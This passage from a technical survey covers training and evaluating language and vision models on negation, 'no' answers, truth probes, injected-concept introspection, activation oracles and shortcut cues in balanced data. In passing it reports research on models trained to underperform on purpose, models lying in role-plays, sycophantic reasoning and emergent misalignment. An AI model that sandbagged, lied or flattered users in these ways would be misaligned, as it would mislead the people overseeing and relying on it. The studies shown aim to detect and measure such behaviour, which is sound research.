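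In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in a much newer model, InternVL-3.5-14B. It correctly answered "no" to about 80% of the simplest questions about absent content, but to only about 20% of detailed questions in which one element was wrong. To address this, they pair each question that fits the picture with a copy in which one detail has changed, such as the colour of a car's bumper. Each question has an accepted answer and a rejected answer that gives the opposite verdict. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

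The *FINER* test also pairs its questions. Each question has five options, so guessing gets both questions in a pair right only 4% of the time. The table gives the pair scores on the smaller of *FINER*'s two image collections.

| Model | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B), before | 25% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B), after | 48% | 38% | 24% | 22% |
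| InternVL-3.5-14B, before | 75% | 68% | 47% | 22% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B, after | 80% | 79% | 71% | 30% |

A 13-billion-parameter model from the LRV-Instruction project scored between 4% and 7% on the same test, barely better than guessing. It is built on an older, weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show which data set is better. The gains from *FINER* also carried over unevenly to other tests. LLaVA-1.6 rose from 78% to 85% on AMBER, which covers objects, attributes and relations. On the two tests of single objects, it stayed at about 88% on POPE and fell from 58% to 57% on DASH.

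Wrong answers that appear only as rejected options may not teach a model to answer "no". Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about positions, colours, numbers and parts. Each question had one correct option and two wrong ones, at least one of them very close to the correct option. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 63% to 86% on the spatial questions of a separate benchmark, but by about 3 points at most on true/false statements. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more often on POPE, and a version trained without the spatial questions answered "true" too often. None of the training questions had "no" or "false" as its correct answer, so the labels did not discourage these tendencies. By contrast, half of the accepted answers in the *FINER* data begin with "No".

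Training data may not be the only cause of the tendency to answer "yes". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) attributes this tendency to an imbalance in attention that involves the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. If that is right, balanced labels may compensate for the attention imbalance without removing it.

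### Training on negated statements

Saying "no" to a false proposition doesn't require a model to understand negation. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) tests negation with 381,300 short statements generated from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. The model must label each statement true or false. For most relations, one fact produces both true and false statements, each in affirmative and negative forms.

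| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Real fact | Bills are commonly part of birds. (True) | Bills are never part of birds. (False) |
| One word replaced | Bills are commonly part of human bodies. (False) | Bills are never part of human bodies. (True) |

Without fine-tuning, the largest LLaMA model called nearly every statement true. It scored 96% and 99% in the two cells where "true" is usually correct, and 3% and 1% in the other two. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, scored between 86% and 96% in three cells but only 6% on negated statements with a replaced word. It judged affirmative statements well and called almost every negated one false. This is the points system that gets three of the four cells right without combining the proposition with the negation.

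Fine-tuning on 268,505 statements raised Vicuna-13B's accuracy on statements about other facts from 58% to 96%, even though two human checkers had agreed with only about 90% of the labels in a sample. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers also trained separate copies on parts of the data. In the table, clausal negation denies the whole clause, as in "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers". Sub-clausal negation attaches to one part of the clause, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

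| Training data | Affirmative statements | Clausal negation | Sub-clausal negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | 96% | 6% | 7% |
| Negated only | 5% | 96% | 96% |
| Affirmative and clausal | 96% | 96% | 35% |
| Affirmative and sub-clausal | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Everything | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The copy trained only on affirmative statements got about 94% of the negated ones wrong, far more than it would have by guessing. It answered as it would if it judged only the underlying fact and ignored the negation. The copy trained only on negated statements learned the reverse rule, answering "false" when the underlying fact was true, even when the statement contained no negation. A model could fit either half of the data while ignoring the negation, but it couldn't fit both halves that way.

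Training on both halves didn't always carry over to new forms of negation. The copy whose negative training statements were all clausal scored 35% on sub-clausal negation, so it mostly treated those statements as affirmative. But training on sub-clausal negation transferred almost perfectly to clausal negation. Three of the six types of negation added to the affirmative statements led to scores of about 95% or more on every other type, although the types overlap. These results are more mixed than García-Ferrero and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on superficial cues that don't transfer.

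The results look worse in their other transfer test, where they trained Vicuna on one of 11 sentence patterns at a time and no pattern transferred to all the others. Two of the patterns could hardly have done so, because they build statements from antonyms, such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context". In these patterns, the negated form is true and the affirmative form is false whichever words fill the gaps. A model trained on only one of them can therefore score perfectly by answering from the framing alone, as it can on a set of framing pairs without truth balance.

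The choice of negation words matters too. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* gave BERT and RoBERTa extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation, which improved their scores on CondaQA and eight other negation tests. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) used similar training with over 200 negation cues and found that negation by a prefix or suffix, as in "unhappy", helped substantially more than single words such as "not". Many words with such prefixes or suffixes are contraries of the original word, though, so they are risky in framing pairs.

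*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic data with many negations made models clearly better at matching pictures with negated descriptions, but the models still made errors when descriptions differed only slightly in what they negated.

### Truth probes

The one-sided failure in *This is not a Dataset* also appears in truth probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. *Truth is Universal* describes an early probe that was trained only on affirmative statements. Later researchers showed that it failed on negated ones.

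Such a probe learns a mixture of the two signals described earlier, the truth of the whole statement and the truth of the proposition inside it. The researchers measured how often each signal gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. The first signal did so 98% of the time on affirmative and negated statements combined. The second did so close to 100% of the time on affirmative statements and close to 0% on negated ones.

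Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixed the probes. An ordinary linear classifier then reached 95% on topics missing from its training data. Adding negated statements also improved the probe on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were also missing from its training data. These results are consistent with the proof that no points system can solve an exclusive-or, because the language model has already combined the proposition with the "not" and the probe only has to find the result in the activations.

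Probes trained on the same balanced statements did not all perform equally well. The researchers tested them on 104 clearly honest or clearly dishonest replies from role-plays in which Llama-3-8B sometimes had a reason to lie, such as selling a house with termites. A method that explicitly represents polarity classified 94% of the replies correctly, compared with 79% for the ordinary linear classifier.

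The range of topics also mattered. After the researchers removed both signals from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but not about other topics. Framing pairs about a single subject could similarly teach a model a cue that works only for that subject.

A probe could also respond to the word "not" without tracking its meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) devised a test for this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They start from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without truth labels. CCS makes two versions of each statement, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains the probe so that the two versions' scores add up to about one, with one of them close to zero.

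Sadiekh and colleagues apply CCS to pairs of statements with opposite meanings, one harmful and one safe, and get a "Yes" score and a "No" score for each statement. Their "contradiction index" is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88, so that the probe favors "Yes" for both statements, the index is about 0.77.

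One data set contains 625 pairs of statements, and the two statements in each pair differ by a negation. "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a rule based on that word alone would be right only about 53% of the time. A control version replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger of the 16 models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The index differed by only 0.07 between the negated pairs and a set that also included freely reworded pairs.

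The result suggests that the probes detected how "not" changes a sentence, since "ttt" marks the same statements but was much less useful. The comparison excludes cases where a probe's accuracy was below 62.5%, and harmful and safe statements are not the same as false and true ones. The study also aims to evaluate probes, not improve them. Still, a developer could use the same control to test a fine-tuned model. If the model's answers flip just as reliably when a nonsense word replaces "false", it has learned to react to the template.

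### Warnings that teach the claim

In the experiments above, the correct label depended on the negation. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, trained models on documents without any such label. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that reported each one as fact. They added several sentences before and after each document saying that its content was false. They fine-tuned the large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on one claim at a time, then asked it 50 questions per claim to measure how often it treated the claim as true.

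| Condition | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning, claim presented as fact | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, warnings before and after the document | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning, warnings plus the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning, negation inside the claim | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

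The warnings reduced belief by less than 4 points. Repeating them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The model could interpret the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt, so the problem lies in what it retains from training. Other qualifiers also failed. When the documents described a claim as fiction or gave it a 3% probability, a smaller Qwen model still treated it as true over 97% of the time.

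Sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win" mostly worked. The 7% came from documents saying that an invented man was not a dentist. In open-ended answers, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it still filled in "dentist" when asked to complete a sentence about him. The researchers suspected that the documents had taught the model to associate the man with dentistry. When they left words about dentistry out of the loss, the figure fell to 1.6%.

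The team also tested whether a model could fit the documents without believing the claim. They trained a model on the documents with warnings, together with answers that denied the claim. It learned to deny the claim, and it predicted new documents as well as a model trained without those answers. But when they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned. So a model can fit such documents without believing the claim, but training on the documents alone doesn't maintain this, and why the model drifts towards belief remains unexplained.

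Warnings about behaviour can fail too. Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, each introduced by a warning not to respond like that. One Qwen model behaved badly about as often as it did when trained without the warnings, though this was not true of every model.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, reported a similar result for computer code. Llama-3.2-3B produced insecure code in 16.7% of its outputs before fine-tuning, in 83.3% after training on insecure examples, and in 76.7% after training on the same kind of examples marked "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar calls the last two rates statistically indistinguishable, but they may still differ. The percentages are consistent with as few as 30 outputs per condition. With a sample that small, the gap is two outputs, and the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points.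 The increase from 16.7% after either kind of training is much clearer.

Every output from the model trained on marked examples also contained the warning. The model had therefore learned that the warning and insecure code go together, as they did in its training data. Prose about the same security flaws, without any insecure code, raised the rate only to 33.3%.

### Where to put the negation

These failures only partly carry over to framing pairs. Training on a document rewards a model for predicting every word, including those of the false claim, and a warning at the top doesn't change which words come next. In a framing pair, the question contains the proposition and the answer is the label. If the loss covers only the answer, the model isn't trained to predict "the library opens on Mondays", and it can't lower its loss on both questions by treating the claim as true. The labels serve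 the same purpose as the added denials in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues.

A short experiment that the team left out of the paper supports this distinction. They placed a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to write the usual document as its reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, even though the loss covered the whole document. Presumably it could write the document by taking the claim from the message, without having to store it.

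A developer has good reason to exclude the question from the loss. If the training software includes it, the model learns to reproduce every false proposition in the data. The phrase "Is it false that" is separate from the proposition, like a warning attached to a document. Training on the question would push the model toward believing the proposition, even though the label would still push against it.

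The wording matters most when answers are longer than one word, because the model learns to produce those words. "No, the library is closed on Mondays" is safer than "It is false that the library opens on Mondays", which repeats the false claim intact. The accepted answers in the *FINER* data follow the safer pattern by starting with "Yes" or "No" and then describing what is actually in the picture.

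García-Ferrero and colleagues found that a model trained on negation in only one position sometimes missed it in another. Their results support mixing questions that begin "Is it false that" with questions that have a "not" inside the proposition.

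## How do studies that train models to report on themselves rule out a constant answer?

Some researchers ask a model about itself, for example whether someone has altered its activations or what habits it picked up in fine-tuning. They know the right answer because they made the change, but the change can also push the model towards one answer directly.

The best-known test of this kind comes from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). It uses concept injection, a form of steering. The experimenter records a model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracts the average for unrelated words, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it processes another text. The experimenter tells the model that this may happen and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

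"Yes" is the correct answer whenever there is an injection. But an injection disturbs the model's whole computation, including the part that chooses between "yes" and "no". The model might therefore say "yes" without detecting the injection, for the same reason that it would say "yes" to an unrelated question whose correct answer is "no".

Truth balance doesn't solve this problem. Even if only half of the trials have an injection, a model that says "yes" to every question when an injection disturbs it scores 100%. Researchers therefore combine several controls.

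| Control | What the researchers do | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trials | Ask the same question without an injection | Always saying "yes" |
| Unrelated questions | Inject a concept and ask something with a known answer | Saying "yes" to everything when disturbed |
| Random noise | Inject a meaningless vector of the same size | Saying "yes" after any disturbance |
| Flipped framing | Ask "Are your activations unaltered?" | Leaning towards the word "yes" when disturbed |
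| Neutral labels | Ask for a number or a position | Preferring the word "yes" |

### Training a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injections and name the injected concept. Half of the detection examples had a concept injection, and another quarter paired a concept injection with a prompt that suggested a different concept. The rest were split evenly between random noise and clean trials. If every concept injection counts as a detection, a constant "yes" would have been correct on 75% of these training examples.

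The models did not learn that answer. The table shows three of them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named correctly | False positives on clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 0% |

The clean trials rule out a constant "yes". The noise trials make it unlikely that the models answer "yes" to any disturbance at all, since Gemma correctly rejected noise 94% of the time. When the prompt suggested the wrong concept, Gemma still named the injected one in 89% of trials, so it wasn't just copying the prompt.

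The false-positive rate was not always zero. It was between 4% and 6% when Rivera and Africa varied which word of the prompt received the injection. Gemma's reports were useless when they trained and tested it with injections a quarter of the way through its layers. It reported an injection on every clean trial but on only 44% of the injected ones. They describe this as the model always claiming a detection, which doesn't fit the 44%.

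The trained detector responds to particular directions in the activations. It detected at least 64% of vectors that closely resembled the training vectors, and at most 9% of those that didn't. Random noise vectors point in other directions, so the noise trials can't show whether a concept vector would also make the model say "yes" to an unrelated question.

### One correlation, two conclusions

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama-3.1-8B such questions before any fine-tuning. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores to probabilities. For 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, they measured how much an injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to that of "no", both on a detection question and on control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

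The injection raised "yes" by almost the same amount for both. The two increases correlated at 0.999, and their average difference was −0.006 logits. The abstract therefore calls yes/no detection "fundamentally confounded" in small models.

An appendix to the same paper draws the opposite conclusion. It again reports a correlation of 0.999, in a test with the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", but treats this as confirmation that the model's "yes" answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection and not a bias toward answering "yes".

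A high correlation between the effects on the detection question and the control question doesn't show whether the model has only a yes-bias. Suppose three injections raise the logit for "yes" by 1, 2 and 3 on both questions. The correlation is 1, and the model has a pure yes-bias. If the increases are instead 10, 20 and 30 on the detection question and 1, 2 and 3 on the control, the correlation is still 1, but most of the effect is specific to detection. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the sizes of the increases.

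The appendix also reports an average control signal close to zero, which would be evidence against a yes-bias, but this is probably the main result mislabelled. The figure, −0.006 ± 0.033, is the one the main text gives for the *difference* between the two questions. Two experiments with different questions, layers and strengths would be very unlikely to produce the same correlation, mean and spread. The appendix also defines the signal without subtracting the value for a clean trial, so an average near zero would mean that the model was typically about as likely to answer yes as no when asked whether 1+1=3. The abstract's conclusion fits the numbers better, though they come from only one model.

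### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues replace the yes/no question with one about position. They inject a concept into one of several numbered sentences and ask the model which one. Each position is correct equally often, so with ten sentences, a model that always names the same one scores 10%. A bias towards "yes" can't raise the score because "yes" isn't one of the possible answers.

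With five sentences to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly about 88% of the time at the best combination of layer and injection strength, compared with 20% for guessing. So this model was sensitive to injections, but the yes/no question had hidden it.

They then fine-tuned three Llama models on the ten-sentence version. The scores below are averages over all the layers and strengths they tested.

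| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The evidence that this skill transfers to a new task is weaker. In that task, the model sees two sentences with injections of different strengths and must pick the stronger one. The researchers then swap the strengths, so a model that chooses by position scores 50%. Llama-1B's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they present as a gain of 22 points, but 52.2% is barely better than guessing. The 30.2% is odd because a model that ignored the strengths would score 50%. Training seems to have removed a tendency to pick the weaker injection without teaching the model, on average, to pick the stronger one. The model did reach 100% at its best setting, up from 49.9%.

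The training data also can't teach a model when to say "no", because every example has an injection and every reply starts with the supplied words "Yes, I detect an injected thought". The loss doesn't cover those words, but the model still sees no examples without an injection for contrast. A developer who wants a detector would have to add some.

With position questions, a model might still pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question is. To test this, a researcher could inject a concept into one sentence and ask which sentence mentions the weather, when the correct answer is a different sentence.

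### Shifts that probabilities hide

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without fine-tuning it. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before asking about the injection, so the model had to rely on what remained in its stored activations. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

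They also asked 34 control questions of four kinds. The last column gives the largest change they found with any document they tried.

| Question | Probability of "yes" without injection | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Did we inject a concept? | 0.8% | 39.1 points |
| Answer is "no" (Are you a human?) | Near 0% | Under 0.2 points |
| Answer is "yes" (Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen?) | Near 100% | Under 0.2 points |
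| No clear answer (Does pineapple belong on pizza?) | Near 50% | 8.0 points |
| Common misconception (Do snakes have eyelids?) | Unreliable | 25.8 points |

The tiny changes on plain factual questions are weaker evidence against a yes-bias than they look, because a large shift in logits can barely change a probability that is already near 0 or 1. If *d* is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and no other answer is likely, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Raising *d* from −1 to 2 increases this probability from 27% to 88%, but the same shift from −10 to −7 increases it only from 0.005% to 0.09%.

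The change from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of roughly 4.4 logits. If a control question started at 0.001%, the same shift would raise it to only 0.08%, well within the reported limit of 0.2 points. The factual questions therefore can't rule out that the injection shifted every question towards "yes" by the same number of logits.

The questions with no clear answer are a better control, because probabilities near 50% are the most sensitive to a change in logits. A push of 4.4 logits would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to about 99%, but on these questions it changed by at most 8 percentage points. A uniform push towards "yes" is therefore very unlikely.

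It doesn't rule out the possibility that an injection pushes the model towards uncertainty, shrinking the gap between "yes" and "no". Such a push would move a confident "no" towards "yes" but leave a question at 50% unchanged. The table shows how *d* should change under each explanation.

| Question during an injection | Usual answer | Real detection | Push towards "yes" | Push towards uncertainty |
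|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are your activations altered? | No | Up | Up | Up |
| Are your activations unaltered? | Yes | Down | Up | Down |
| Are you a human? | No | No change | Up | Up |
| Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | Yes | No change | Up | Down |

Flipping the framing of the detection question separates detection from a push towards "yes". It can't separate detection from a push towards uncertainty, because that also moves the answers to both versions of the question in the right direction. Separating those two requires measuring *d* directly with factual questions.

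Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have other evidence that doesn't depend on "yes" or "no". They asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled so that no number was favoured. Neither kind of push would lead a model to the right number. Under the best prompt, the model's internal scores identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread".

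### Controls that resemble the real question

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) point out in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so it can name the concept without recognising it as an injection. They raise the same objection to the list experiment.

They injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, neither fine-tuned for the task. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model gave a false positive on clean trials, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

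Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses about the concept were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. A model can give a default answer to an open question too, and scoring whether it names the correct concept can reveal that default.

These models showed little sign of a general yes-bias on plain questions with the answer "no". An injection even lowered the score of "yes" relative to "no" on such questions, while Hahami and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B. This answers the worry about hidden logit shifts, at least for plain questions.

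The results changed when the control questions copied the story and wording of the real question. These controls asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Even at a setting where its self-reports looked convincing, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and said "yes" to the cow question 16% of the time.

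At those more convincing settings, "yes" was still more common for the real question than for any of the controls, so the researchers consider part of the effect genuine. But most of the bias appeared only in prompts about injected thoughts, so a control question about the Moon would have missed it. A good control question therefore changes only the fact being asked about.

### Reports about trained habits

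Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, ask models about longer-lasting changes. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, most with one main habit each, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any copy describe its habit. The questions stay the same while the model changes, much like keeping a question and changing the document. A constant description would therefore fit very few of the copies.

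A supplementary experiment added yes/no questions to the training data. For each copy, the mixture had 24 questions such as "Do you frequently make non-sequiturs?", 26 that described a behaviour and asked whether the model had it, and 150 open questions. The paper calls this negative-question training, but questions about habits a model lacks are still positively worded, even though the correct answer is no.

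The adapted model was over 90% accurate at judging whether a given description was correct. The appendix doesn't include the share of right answers that were "yes", so if most of the described habits were absent, a tendency to answer "no" could explain much of this accuracy.

The main version of the adapter has the opposite problem. When a model has none of the habits from the training data, the adapter often makes it claim one anyway. One likely reason is that the training answers always describe a habit, so the adapter never learns to report that there is nothing unusual. To reduce false reports, Shenoy and colleagues added a stage of direct preference optimisation, with accurate descriptions as the preferred answers.

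Two models had been trained to underperform on purpose, and the adapter made them report something like this in 33% of their answers. Similar models without the habit gave such reports 15.8% of the time. Given this false-positive rate, the signal is real but much weaker than it would seem from the 33% alone.

Adding copies with harmless habits to the training data lowered the rate at which models reported a group of concerning habits from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that training on so many harmless examples biased the adapter toward harmless answers.

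### Informative scores behind a constant "no"

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, usually those of the model it was copied from. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a million training examples, about a third of which are yes/no questions. These questions come from seven data sets of 48,000 examples each, on subjects such as whether a statement is true, which tense it uses or whether a review is positive. The oracle receives activations from the text instead of the text itself.

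Two of the data sets already had true and false examples. The others had only correct categories, so the researchers replaced the category with a wrong one in a random half of the examples. For example, an article about science might be paired with the question "Is this article about sports?" and the answer "no". The researchers also had a model write about 20 wordings of each type of question, and checked that "yes" and "no" were roughly equally common in every task.

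This rules out a constant answer in training, but the question alone may still predict the answer if some categories are more common than others. Suppose 70% of articles are about sport and 10% are about each of three other subjects. With this method, "yes" is right for 87.5% of the questions about sport and 25% of the questions about the other subjects. A model could score 80% without using the activations by answering "yes" to questions about sport and "no" to the rest, even though the labels are split evenly overall.

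Balanced training also didn't prevent a constant answer on new tasks. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "no" regardless of the question. On a test of whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.83.

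The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a model's scores rank "yes" cases above "no" cases, without requiring a fixed cut-off between the two. The ROC curve plots the share of "yes" cases that score above a cut-off against the share of "no" cases that do, for every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with ties counted as half. A model that gives every case the same score therefore has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

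Suppose the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is −1, −2 and −5 for three sycophantic texts and −4, −6 and −7 for three non-sycophantic texts. All six differences are below zero, so the model answers "no" every time and its accuracy is 50%. But if each sycophantic text is paired with each non-sycophantic one, the sycophantic text has the higher difference in eight of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −3 would raise the accuracy to 83%.

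The gap between 0.50 and 0.83 therefore means the oracle extracted useful information from the activations but had its cut-off in the wrong place. Bauer and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study found such oracles close to chance, and they recommend AUC for yes/no tests. They also found that AUC depends less on how a question is worded.

A user who reads only the oracle's answers would still see "no" every time, so accuracy better shows how well the oracle works in practice. Adjusting the cut-off requires a set of cases with known answers. AUC also cannot replace control questions. If an injection makes "yes" more likely on every question, injected trials will rank above clean ones and the AUC will be high, even if the model detects nothing.

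The same distinction could matter for another result from Karvonen and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. The models answered over 80% of open questions correctly, such as questions about someone's favourite sport. They answered only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts correctly, where yes and no were the right answer equally often. The researchers took this as a sign that the knowledge was fragile. A strong bias towards one answer could also produce a score near 50%, and AUC would help to distinguish between these explanations.

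### Recognising one's own summaries

Self-recognition training has the model choose between texts instead of answering "yes" or "no". In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed a model an article with two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1. The model had to answer "1" or "2" to identify its own. They used 2,000 such examples to counter emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general.

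A model can still be biased toward one position, and the paper doesn't say whether the model's own summary came first in half of the examples. This affects how to interpret one of the main findings, that training on harmful data usually reduced self-recognition to about 50%. On a balanced test, a model that always answered "1" would get the same score as one that could no longer recognize its own summaries.

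A model can also choose correctly without recognising its own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, one earlier study found that models could learn this task very well, while another found that untrained models just chose the answer they thought was best. A model could learn to spot Claude's style, or to pick the longer summary if its own were usually longer. Tagade and colleagues accept this uncertainty because they are interested in how the training affects behaviour, whatever the model learns.

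Their control used the same format but assigned "1" or "2" at random. No rule can predict random labels on new examples, so a model does best by giving each answer a 50% chance, and training on these labels teaches it to ignore any difference between the summaries. In Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, this training increased the misalignment caused by harmful data, whether it came before or after the training on that data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers couldn't measure them.

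Training with correct labels generally reduced misalignment, so the prompt format and the habit of answering with a number can't explain its benefit. The labels had to match the summaries in some way. But the random-label control can't show that authorship mattered, because random labels remove every learnable pattern, including style, length and any pattern in the positions in the correctly labelled data. A more specific control would keep the positions balanced and train the model on another consistent rule, such as choosing the summary that mentions more names.

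## Which shortcuts remain in a balanced fine-tuning set?

The length or style of a summary can reveal who wrote it, and similar cues can remain in a set of framing pairs. The proposition alone doesn't predict the label, but a model can predict the label by combining the framing with a cue that predicts whether the proposition is true. The formatting and order of the examples can also leak the labels.

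### Combinations of words

Suppose a writer makes propositions false by overstating them, so that "always" appears in 80 false propositions and 20 true ones. The developer asks about each of the 100 propositions in both the positive and the negative framing.

| Question contains | "Yes" labels | "No" labels |
|---|---|---|
| "always" | 100 | 100 |
| "Is it true that" and "always" | 20 | 80 |
| "Is it false that" and "always" | 80 | 20 |

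A check of single words would not flag "always", but a model that treats every proposition containing it as false gets both questions right in 80 of the 100 pairs, so pair accuracy doesn't expose the rule either. Niven and Kao suspected a joint cue like this when BERT scored above chance after training on flipped arguments.

In older work on small models, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, 2023) tested whether balancing thousands of words at once removes such biases. They used tasks where no single word should reveal the answer, such as natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the SNLI dataset for this task, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" were labeled "contradiction" and only 13 had another label.

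They weighted the training examples differently in the loss so that each word would appear equally often with each label. The table shows the average gap between the actual label shares and the shares expected without bias. QNLI is a second inference dataset, and QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Gap for single words, before and after | Gap for word pairs, before and after |
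|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057, 0.040 | 0.059, 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042, 0.012 | 0.134, 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154, 0.047 | 0.215, 0.224 |

Balancing single words worsened the imbalance in pairs of neighbouring words, and on SNLI that imbalance doubled. On a fourth dataset, the method failed to balance even the single words.

The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a biased word came with its usual label and on those where it came with an unusual one. An unbiased model's errors would be spread evenly over the two groups. If errors were spread evenly, the probability of a difference as large as the one they saw would be at most about 1 in 30 trillion on SNLI and 1 in 80,000 on QQP. They found no clear sign of bias on QNLI.

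These probabilities show that some bias remained but not how much. On SNLI, some of that bias may come from single words, since the reweighting removed only 30% of their average imbalance. The rare examples are another likely cause. Fully balancing "nobody" would require giving each of the 13 exceptions about 360 times the weight of an ordinary example, and a model can memorise 13 sentences without learning anything general from them.

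Serrano and her colleagues concluded that changing the distribution of existing data may not be enough to remove bias. That seems right when thousands of overlapping words have to be balanced, but balancing one known shortcut is much easier. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) still uses models fine-tuned on shortcut-balanced data as the standard that its method approaches.

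The comparison of usual and unusual labels also works for framing pairs. In the example above, the developer would measure accuracy separately on false propositions that contain "always" and true propositions that contain it. If the model scores 95% on the first group and 60% on the second, it is probably relying on "always". Pooling the words most strongly associated with truth or falsehood gives a larger sample than testing each word alone.

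### Length, hedging and style

Suppose a developer copies true propositions from an encyclopedia and has a language model write the false ones. The true propositions average 20 words and often contain hedges such as "usually", while the false ones average 12 words and rarely contain hedges. The fine-tuned model can use length or hedging to tell which propositions are true, and it will answer both the positive and negative versions of each question correctly.

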